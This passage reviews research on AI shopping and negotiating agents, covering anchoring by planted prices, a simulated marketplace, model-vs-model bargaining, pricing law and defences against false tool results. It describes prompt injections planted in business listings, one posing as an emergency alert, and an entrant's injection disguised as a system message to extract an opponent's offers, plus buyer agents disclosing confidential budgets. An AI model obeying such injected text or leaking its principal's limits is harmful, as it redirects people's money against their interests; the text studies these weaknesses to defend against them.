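Suppose 10,000 buyers each misjudge a camera's value with a standard deviation of $50. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by 50 cents. With a correlation of 0.3 it is off by about $27, and with a correlation of 1 by the full $50. When errors are correlated, adding more buyers hardly reduces the error in the average.

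*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions that share a model also share its errors and lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. Identical agents don't quite reach that extreme, since one model can give different answers to the same text. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms screening job applicants or borrowers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. This can happen without an attack or unusual shock.

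Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found substantial agreement, especially among larger models and those from the same company. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any such finding depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models. Many models get hard questions wrong, so some shared errors reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a shared flaw. For example, two agents that both overvalue an obscure camera may have had the same poor information.

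Unlike these chance errors, a planted figure pushes in a direction the seller chooses. If a list price pushes every agent upward, averaging across agents does not remove the push, even when their other errors are independent. Variety among models protects buyers in a different way, because a number that works on one model can fail on another. The wording "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" was worth 22.3 per cent of the price to GPT-4o and nothing to Llama-3.3-70B. A seller facing both models would gain only from the customers using GPT-4o, unless it could tell which model was reading and tailor the wording to it.

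### A simulated market

Tests with one buyer and one seller can't show how such weaknesses affect a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives order proposals and pays for one. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

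Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacks any of them is worth nothing:

customer's utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so the customer values them at $40. Paying $18 to a restaurant that meets every requirement gives a utility of 22. Paying $15 to one without the required outdoor seating gives a utility of −15, so an agent that looks only for the lowest price can do badly.

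GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers when the program gave agents the three best-matching businesses. Results were worse when agents had to write their own searches, but the leading commercial models still did better than simply buying the cheapest matching menu.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer utility fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

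#### The first offer usually wins

The agents strongly favored whichever business sent a proposal first. First proposals won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and third proposals rarely won. Bansal and colleagues summarize this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but their mildest case falls below that range. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, first proposals won 60 per cent of the time and third proposals 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

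Bansal and colleagues call this anchoring on the first proposal, but it can happen without any number influencing the agent, because an agent that pays as soon as it sees an acceptable offer never compares prices. To test for a numeric effect, an experimenter would keep the order of the proposals fixed, change the price in the first one, and see whether the agent became more willing to accept a high price in the second. The two effects need different remedies, since making an agent wait for three proposals would remove the advantage of speed but not the influence of the first price.

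They can also reinforce each other. A restaurant that knows its proposal will arrive first and probably win has little reason to offer its lowest price.

Position in the search results mattered less. The stronger models chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of list order. But Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the third one listed in 57.1 per cent of restaurant searches and 66.7 per cent of contractor searches.

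#### Manipulation by model

In another test, a business put manipulative text in its own description. The researchers compared an honest description with five others:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented popularity, including a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings that nearby competitors had caused food poisoning
- a simple prompt injection telling agents to choose this business
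- a stronger injection that posed as an emergency alert about the competitors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, though the stronger injection had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B and the open model GPT-OSS-20b were much more vulnerable. Injections often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary persuasion also increased payments to it. Qwen3-14B seldom paid the manipulator, but it often failed to complete any payment, so this isn't evidence of resistance.

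None of the tests included a false price, and the claim about 50,000 customers came with a slogan and an invented review, so the market provides evidence about persuasion in general, not about numbers alone. It also shows that resistance to persuasion doesn't protect a model from other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood every manipulation, but it was one of two models that in some conditions accepted the first proposal every time.

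### When agents of unequal ability trade

In the simulated market, every customer's agent ran on the same model. Real buyers and sellers will use different models, and Liang and Xu found that the choice of provider affects who gets the surplus. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees, each given a budget of $100, told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting them. In the market with binding results, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

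Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of that.

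Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having an Opus buyer, so the two groups probably also bought different things.

One folding bike in need of repair sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same owner and buyer. In the Opus sale, the seller suggested $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference. If agents always did this, every extra $10 on the asking price would add $5 to the sale price. Opus also asked more than Haiku for a lab-grown ruby, opening at $60 and selling it for $65 after several buyers competed. Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35. Higher opening prices may explain part of Opus's advantage, but the experiment didn't vary them separately from the model.

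People who had told their agents to bargain aggressively set asking prices about $26 higher and sold their items for about $6 more. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no significant effect. This is consistent with higher asking prices raising sale prices, but people who ask more may also own better things.

The participants hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a fairness scale where 4 is balanced, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. A difference of a few dollars per item is hard to notice, and these were colleagues trading with their employer's money. The result still resembles the surveys by Takenami and colleagues, in which buyer agents reported satisfaction after paying more, though here it was people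 who missed the loss.

#### Cars, electronics and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations over real products, from phones to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The baseline paired two DeepSeek-R1 agents. When a weaker model replaced one of them, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more as the buyer or received 7 to 14 per cent less as the seller.

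These percentages come from the 39 products that every pairing traded, and the average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million. Houses must dominate that average, so the figures may not apply to someone buying a phone. The percentages for sellers also understate the damage to their profits, because the wholesale cost doesn't fall with the price.

The study found that sellers could steer buyers using the buyers' own confidential budgets. Sellers asked early in the conversation how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers answered, although they had been instructed not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The sellers then aimed their offers at that figure, and some buyers whose budgets were 20 per cent above the retail price paid more than retail. One of the Project Deal agents likewise announced that it had up to $100 for a bike.

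Buyers with larger budgets also got discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller. Part of the difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a deal at a discount. But the researchers also saw buyers with ample budgets accept the first price within their budget. The goal was to pay as little as possible, so the budget should have served only as a limit, but these agents treated it as a guide to what to pay.

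#### A competition among negotiators

A stronger position doesn't help an agent if the other side leaves. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 participants from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then competed, completing 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, rental contracts and job offers.

A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness. Dominant agents got a larger share when they reached a deal but caused more negotiations to fail. Warm agents earned slightly fewer points per deal but did better overall because they reached more deals, and an agreement on ordinary terms is better than none. Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better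 in other ways.

The risk that the other side will walk away limits how far a seller could push an extreme number. Most of the negotiations that Liang and Xu observed ended in agreement, but according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), opponents routinely walked away from an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics.

Another successful entrant used prompt injection to extract its opponent's numbers. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Revealing a reservation price this way hurts an agent more than an anchor could, because the other side can then ask for exactly that price.

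### Would agents still be better than people?

The fair comparison for a biased agent is often a biased shopper. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model what happens when an agent without any bias replaces one. Their market has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A shopper who cares about quality to a degree θ gets this benefit from buying:

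true utility = θ × quality − price

A shopping platform carries only two of the products, and without AI its customers see only those two. They also give too much weight to the attribute that stands out, the one on which the two products differ by the larger proportion. In equilibrium that attribute is price, so they multiply quality by a factor δ below 1, which makes them more sensitive to price than they should be.

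Guo and colleagues compare two uses of AI. In the first, an assistant shows the shopper the two products that suit them best, and the shopper chooses between them with the usual distortion. In the second, an agent considers all three products and picks the one with the highest true utility, which removes the distortion. Sellers know which system is in use and set their prices with that in mind.

Removing a human error doesn't necessarily lower prices, because price-sensitive shoppers force sellers to compete. The paper's formulas give the following results if the qualities are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, θ is evenly spread between 0 and 2, and δ is 0.7:

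| Market | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, platform carries A and C | 1.47 | not seen | 0.15 | 1.21 |
| No AI, platform carries A and B | 0.82 | 0.25 | not seen | 1.75 |
| Agent chooses among all three | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

Consumer surplus is the true utility that shoppers get from their purchases. If the platform used to carry A and C, the agent brings in a new competitor, so prices fall and consumers gain. If it used to carry A and B, which are close rivals, the agent gives more weight to quality, which lets both sellers charge more. Consumers then lose on average, even though each gets the product that is best for them at the new prices.

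The assistant can leave a shopper worse off, which Guo and colleagues call an alignment paradox. A shopper who used to choose A over C may now see A beside B. A is cheaper than before and still the best choice, but the price difference between A and B stands out, so the shopper switches to B. Consumers as a whole can still gain from an assistant, and in the model they always do when the platform carries A and C.

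The model assumes an agent that knows each shopper's preferences exactly and judges quality perfectly. The agents in the shopping experiments did neither, and the model leaves out crossed-out prices and sales claims. Its results are best read as the benefit delegation could bring if agents had no such weaknesses. A real agent might remove the human distortion but add one of its own, which sellers could then take into account when setting prices. Comparing the two distortions requires people and agents to make the same purchases under the same incentives, and Cherep and colleagues did this only for their original product pairs.

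### What has happened outside simulations

Firms already use agents for transactions. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate with suppliers. Guo and colleagues list Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys from other merchants' sites after the customer confirms the order. They also cite Adobe's finding that traffic from AI tools to American retail sites rose by 693.4 per cent in the 2025 holiday season, from a small base. Another report they cite says retailers now edit their sites to appear more often in AI recommendations.

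That last practice shows that sellers respond to AI readers, but not that they plant numbers to mislead those readers. The first-proposal advantage, the effects of manipulative descriptions and the overpayment by buyers who revealed their budgets all come from simulations. Project Deal involved real goods and money, but the participants were all volunteers from one company and no one was trying to exploit the agents. The predictions about market prices under delegation come only from theory.

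A field study would be difficult without the cooperation of a marketplace or an agent provider. An agent might pay a high price for many reasons. To attribute the price to a suspicious number, an outsider would need to know what the agent read, which model it used and what it would have paid without that number.

### Former prices in American and European law

Many countries regulate crossed-out prices because such prices influence people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Guides Against Deceptive Pricing (16 CFR Part 233) explain when a crossed-out price is deceptive. A former price is legitimate if the seller offered the product at that price openly, in good faith, and for a reasonably substantial period, even if no one bought it.

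In one example from the guides, a shop that normally sells a pen for $7.50 raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting few or no sales, then returns to $7.50 and advertises a bargain. The advertisement is deceptive even though $10 is a real former price, because the shop set that price only to make the later one look low. The guides also cover list prices, which can mislead if few sellers in the area charge them. The guides only interpret the law, so the Commission would still have to show a violation of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

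The European Union uses a more mechanical rule. Since 2022, the Price Indication Directive has required a shop that announces a price reduction to state the prior price, generally the lowest it charged in at least the previous 30 days. The pen's prior price would be $7.50, so the shop would have no reduction to announce. In a 2024 case about the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertised percentage discount must also be calculated from the prior price. Member countries may make exceptions for perishable or newly launched goods.

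Both systems would prohibit a seller from inventing a $120 former price for $60 headphones, but neither stops a seller from actually charging $120 for two months, selling very few, and then crossing that price out. An agent that counts the difference as money saved makes the same mistake whether the former price was invented or real. Both systems restrict opening offers even less, because a seller who asks $520 for a camera makes no claim about what it used to cost.

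### If only software read the number

The EU's 30-day rule is the easiest to apply to agents, because a regulator can check it against the shop's price records without asking whom the announcement misled. A seller could still dispute whether listing a former price in a data feed for software counts as announcing a reduction to consumers. The Commission's 2024 rule against fake reviews also focuses on the seller's conduct, which matters because ratings strongly influence shopping agents.

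General bans on deception are harder to apply. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer and change a purchase. If an agent reads a false former price and completes the order, its principal may never have believed anything about that price.

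A regulator could reply that the false discount reaches a person if the agent repeats it when asking the customer to approve the purchase. Neither test requires proof that a particular consumer was misled, only that the practice was likely to mislead. A seller also shouldn't escape liability merely because the customer used an agent, so one could treat what the agent reads as information given to the customer, as the law often does with human agents.

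A more serious difficulty is choosing the standard for judging deception. Nine models bought an obviously fake Christmas deal in 37 per cent of runs, but the seller could argue that a reasonable consumer would have seen through it. The Commission's policy is to judge a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on reasonable members of that group, so it might consider the effect on people who sensibly rely on shopping agents. In Europe, the Court of Justice accepted in the 2024 *Compass Banca* case that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. Neither principle settles how the law should treat a weakness that only software has.

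American law also bans unfair practices, even when they deceive no one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The Commission has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A loss of $4 for each of 30,000 camera buyers fits that description, and a buyer can hardly avoid an effect that takes about 1,800 purchases to detect. Calling a high but honest opening price an unfair practice would be much more contentious.

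In private lawsuits, buyers often have to show that they relied on the false claim. In *Hinojos v. Kohl's* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian shopper to sue because he said he would not have bought the goods without the false former prices. A person whose agent did the shopping can't testify to that, but an expert might be able to provide better evidence by rerunning the purchase many times with and without the false former price. The expert would need the same version of the model and a record of the page.

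Other areas of law already deal with automated decisions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every US state, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms, so the principal can't cancel a bad deal just because nobody read it. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a machine that responds without human involvement. A prosecutor must still prove dishonesty, so the Act would apply more readily to a forged invoice than to a high asking price.

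A court may look for human intent behind software, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's platform, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were based on a mistake. The court rejected that argument, looking mainly at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. By that reasoning, a seller's records of testing hundreds of prices against a buyer's model could be important evidence. But the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and the developer of a language model can't foresee its individual decisions in the same way.

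Consumer protection law generally does not cover firms that buy from other firms. A company whose purchasing agent accepts an inflated quote would have to rely on contract law, the law of misrepresentation or rules on misleading business advertising.

### What spoofing rules add

Financial law already covers false signals sent to software. Spoofing means placing an order to mislead other traders, then withdrawing it before anyone can accept it. The US Commodity Exchange Act defines it by the trader's "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", so prosecutors needn't show that a person believed the order was genuine. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also prohibits orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

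Michael Coscia was the first person criminally convicted of spoofing in the United States. He used a program to place large futures orders and cancel them within a fraction of a second. These orders moved prices toward small orders that he actually wanted filled. They disappeared too quickly for people to react, so mainly other trading programs responded to them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

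The rules against spoofing apply to financial markets, not to sales of cameras or consulting contracts. Their approach could still work elsewhere, because it depends on the sender's intention rather than on what an average consumer would believe. A seller agent that invents a rival bid of $500 to hurry a buyer is doing something very similar to spoofing, but one that opens at $520 and would accept that price is not.

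Exploiting a predictable program isn't always illegal, even in finance. Two Norwegian day traders worked out how a broker's trading program adjusted its prices after small trades, and they profited by trading against it. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them of market manipulation in 2012. Their trades were genuine, and opening offers in a negotiation usually are too. Lawmakers who wanted to ban numbers tuned to steer a buyer's model would have to explain why exploiting a weakness in that model is worse than exploiting one in a broker's program.

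### Rules and disputes since 2025

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". This is true of rules written specifically for such agents, but existing law still applies to their transactions. The seller of the headphones, for example, has the same duties about former prices whether a person or an AI agent visits the page.

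Recent measures cover parts of the problem. A US rule on hidden fees, in force since May 2025, requires sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, which helps an agent that reads only the first figure. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but the ban protects people from AI and doesn't stop sellers from using prices to manipulate an AI agent.

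In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser, alleging that the agent entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the user's permissions. The dispute is about access to a shop rather than the accuracy of its prices, but if courts treat the agent as the user for access, it would be harder for a seller to argue that misleading the agent didn't mislead the user.

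An agent that discloses its model could also help sellers choose the crossed-out price that works best on it. A New York law that took effect in 2025 requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a consumer's personal data. The law may not cover this practice, because a model's name may not count as personal data and a shop could show every customer the same current price while varying only the crossed-out one.

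## Can prompts, reasoning or training make an agent resist?

A good intervention would make an agent respond less to uninformative numbers without making it respond less to informative ones. Some recent models already come close to ignoring only the uninformative ones. In Jhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an anchoring index of 0.02 when a random generator supplied the number and 0.49 when a reliable source supplied the same number. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the indices were −0.03 and 0.43. Many studies of interventions report only the index for uninformative numbers, which would also improve if the agent ignored everything it read.

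### Telling the agent to ignore the number

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt. Lou and Sun tried this in the December 2024 version of *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, a paper that a journal published in 2026. They used 12 forecasting questions, such as what the temperature would be next Sunday. Each prompt included a relevant fact, such as last Sunday's temperature, and a high or low prediction from a forecasting game. GPT-4o and GPT-4 answered each version 30 times.

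Lou and Sun then tried four changes to the prompt. They told the models to reason step by step (known as chain of thought), to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to review and correct their own answer. The anchoring index for each question follows from the published differences between answers. These are the averages over the 12 questions:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
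|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Reflection | 0.80 | 0.87 |

None of the changes helped noticeably, and the small differences between rows could be due to chance. An agent can reasonably give a prediction some weight, but not after the user has said to ignore it. The instruction also described the prediction as coming from an expert, which may have made it more persuasive. Warning buyers did little better in Takenami and colleagues' negotiations, where GPT-4o recovered only about a sixth of its loss.

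Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better on eight of the 12 questions. On one of them, it answered 60.9 or 75.7 with one prediction, 68.5 with both, and 68.0 with neither. On these eight, the two predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, so their effects canceled out. On the other four they didn't, and GPT-4's answer stayed far from the one it gave without predictions. A buyer could use this method by collecting prices from independent sources, but a seller who supplied both numbers could make both high.

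### Small changes on unfamiliar questions

The researchers behind SynAnchors, the set of 100 questions chosen to be unfamiliar to models, tested a wider range of interventions on two small models. Huang and colleagues counted how many questions still met their criteria for anchoring:

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated number | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated number |
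|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Helpful background facts | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| Two-phase reasoning | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

In two-phase reasoning, the model first sets out a standard for judging the question and then answers. This halved the share of comparison questions on which Llama's answers were anchored, the largest improvement in the table, but with this method unrelated numbers seemed to affect both models more. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, slightly reduced the effect of unrelated numbers and did not change the results on comparison questions. Huang and colleagues also tried DoLa, which chooses words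 by contrasting an early layer's predictions with those of the last layer, but it made little difference overall.

Many of these changes are tiny. With 60 comparison questions, a drop from 38.3 to 36.7 per cent is a difference of one question. Some of the increases may also result from the measure, which compares answers given with an unrelated number to answers given without one. If only the prompts with a number included the background facts, a model that used those facts to improve its estimate would look more anchored. The tests did not measure accuracy or include informative numbers, so they can't show whether the improvements made answers less accurate or led models to ignore useful numbers.

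### When longer reasoning helps

SynAnchors gave some support to longer reasoning, since the two models that reasoned at length were anchored least often. But those models also differed from the others in size and training. Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison when they tested two sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning. The table shows the override rates, which count how often an agent repeated a false tool result on questions it had answered correctly without the tool:

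| Model | Web search | Code executor | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 75.2% | 52.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 38.5% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 66.4% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 44.1% | 17.0% | 22.7% |

Reasoning helped considerably with search and arithmetic but not with summaries from a sub-agent. This would make sense if reasoning protects a model mainly when it can check the number against something. A model can work out that a logarithm is wrong, but if it receives a summary without the original document, it can only compare the summary with its memory of that document.

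The same explanation may account for why chain of thought failed in Lou and Sun's experiment. Reasoning cannot prove that a forecast of 76 degrees for next Sunday is wrong. Lou and Sun also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were not trained to reason at length, while Takenami and colleagues reported mixed results for buyers that were, o1 and QwQ. A prompt that asks for a few steps of reasoning may not have the same effect as that training.

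An agent is unlikely to work out what a used camera is worth by reasoning alone. Reasoning may help if it prompts the agent to look up past sales. Without access to those sales, an agent that reasons for longer may only produce a longer justification for the seller's price.

Reasoning can also make an agent rely less on numbers from reliable sources. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on low and high reasoning settings. Its index for random numbers was about the same on both, at 0.04 and 0.03, but its index for the reliable source fell from 0.22 on the low setting to 0.01 on the high one. This did no harm in the test, because the source's figures were wrong and the model already knew many of the answers. The same change would make an agent less accurate if it were uncertain and the source were right.

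### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar idea by asking models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for its likelihood. The weights had to add up to 1, and a program calculated the weighted mean.

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of birds, then estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave these estimates:

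| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300% |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500% |
| **Weighted mean** | | **1.925%** |

When Jhang asked for a single estimate in a separate call, the model answered 2 per cent.

The five-estimate format had opposite effects on two models' response to random anchors. The average index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between estimates, but all five estimates came from one reply to a prompt containing the anchor. If the anchor raises each estimate of a camera's value by $20, it raises their average by $20 too.

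These comparisons describe what happened in the sample but don't test whether it would happen again. Jhang planned no tests for Qwen3-8B, and dropped the test of the format on gpt-oss-120b because a pilot suggested that 50 questions would be too few. The 95 per cent intervals for both changes include zero, running from −1.96 to 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.78 to 1.13 for gpt-oss-120b.

Even the starting points are uncertain. With single estimates, the interval for Qwen3-8B's index is −0.23 to 2.23. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is −0.94 to 0.98, so its average of 0.039 is weak evidence that the model resists random numbers. Claude Sonnet 5.5's interval of −0.07 to 0.10 is much stronger evidence. Jhang formally tested the format's effect on anchoring only for Sonnet, and found no reliable change.

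Jhang found clearer evidence that asking for several estimates can make answers worse. In another experiment, the models read about a situation, learned which outcome had followed, and estimated the probability of that outcome, so the right answer was 100 per cent. When gpt-oss-120b had to give five estimates instead of one, its answers fell 10.7 points further short of 100. The format made it give less weight to a fact it had just received. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers came 4.2 points closer to 100 with five estimates.

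The request for weights can do harm by itself. In a preregistered follow-up, four models, including Qwen3-8B, solved probability problems that have an exact answer under Bayes' rule. The average errors were:

- 5.1 percentage points with a single estimate
- 7.8 points with several estimates and no weights
- 10.5 points with several estimates and weights
- 0.8 points when the model worked through the arithmetic before giving one answer

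Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The harm therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates themselves, and not from the averaging. When an agent has enough data to calculate an answer, asking it to do so looks much better than asking it for five guesses.

### Instructions to check tool results

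Yang and colleagues tested three instructions for handling doubtful tool results on six models. The first told the agent to compare each result with its own knowledge and the requirements of the task. The second told it to verify conflicting results by using tools again, and the third told it to report any conflict to the user and explain its answer. The researchers also measured accuracy when the tools worked properly, which shows the cost of each instruction:

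| Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Report conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False results adopted, search | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| False results adopted, sub-agent | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| False results adopted, executor | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy with correct results, search | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy with correct results, sub-agent | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
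| Accuracy with correct results, executor | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The instruction to compare prevented the most errors in search, but it also led agents to reject some correct results. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many results are false. If a share c of search results is false, the instruction prevents 7.8 × c errors per hundred questions and causes 3.3 × (1 − c) new ones. These are equal when

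c = 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 0.30

The instruction would therefore help overall only if more than about 30 per cent of an agent's searches returned false results. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that an agent that rejects a false answer always finds the right one. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although a planted price might do far more harm than a wrong fact.

The instruction to verify lowered adoption of false search results by 5.4 points without reducing accuracy, though it required extra tool calls. In the executor test, it prevented about a quarter of the copied errors, even though rerunning the same code repeated the error. A second, independent tool might have helped more. The agent still adopted seven out of ten false search results, so the instruction is an easy improvement but not a reliable defense.

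Asking an agent to check again can also backfire if the request repeats the suspect number, as happened with Claude in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. The request has to direct the agent to new evidence.

### Reliability labels

A tool provider could label its results to show how far an agent should trust them. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted 75.4 per cent of the false results without labels, 70.3 per cent with a "Low" label and 74.9 per cent with a "High" label. The gap was smaller with numerical scores, at 71.5 per cent for a score of 0.10 and 73.7 per cent for 0.95. Which source was named also made little difference, with models adopting 72.4 per cent of false results attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1 per cent of those attributed to X.

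One model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounted for nearly half of the average improvement from the "Low" label. Its adoption rate fell from 81.4 to 67.2 per cent with that label, but it also fell to 74.6 per cent with the "High" label, so part of the drop was a reaction to having any label, or to the instruction that came with it.

The researchers labeled only false results, so the experiment can't measure how often an agent would reject a correct result wrongly marked as unreliable. Interested parties could also influence the labels. For example, a marketplace that earns a commission from a seller has a reason to rate that seller's data highly.

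### Training and steering against false results

Training the models helped less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on factual questions with artificial search results, using several standard methods. In one, the models learned to imitate successful answers, including some that did not follow a false result. In another, direct preference optimization, they learned from pairs of responses to the same false result, where the preferred response did not follow it. A third method rewarded correct answers whether the search result was true or false.

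Imitation training reduced the adoption of false results in Qwen3-30B but raised it from 68.8 to 78.6 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy with correct results also fell from 94.5 to 85.6 per cent. The preference method reduced adoption in all three models, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points. Qwen3-30B had the largest reduction, but its accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Rewarding correct answers preserved accuracy but reduced adoption only in Qwen3-30B. These results apply only to the amount of training the researchers tried, so larger training runs might do better.

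They also found that a simple classifier could tell from the models' activations whether the code executor had returned a correct or a false number. It was almost perfect, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So even when the models copied false numbers, their activations contained information that could have helped them reject those numbers.

Activation steering tries to use such information. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations after false and correct results, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the activations while the model wrote its answer. On 100 new problems, a moderate strength made Qwen3-30B copy fewer false numbers and answer more questions correctly, with no loss when the executor worked properly. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also copied less, but their accuracy hardly improved, so they must often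 have replaced the executor's wrong number with another wrong answer. At the highest strength, all three models became less accurate even when the executor's results were correct.

Arithmetic is a favorable case for this method because the models could solve most of the problems themselves. When a model cannot estimate a used camera's value well, its activations may contain no sign that a seller's price is inflated.

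A training method that only made a model more confident could also lower its anchoring index without improving its judgment, because confident models resist anchors even when they are wrong. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that training after the initial stage changed the strength of the link between confidence and resistance. They also found that high anchors had more influence than low ones, so a test that combines the two may understate the risk to buyers.

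### Training for the principal's interest

Most training teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, which doesn't settle what a buying agent should do when a seller asks about its budget. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to act for a principal against an opponent. They wanted an agent to withhold information the opponent could exploit, such as a spending limit, and to base its decisions on evidence the principal had authorized. Their data contained 10,298 examples from 42 kinds of situation, including bargaining, shopping and financial advice.

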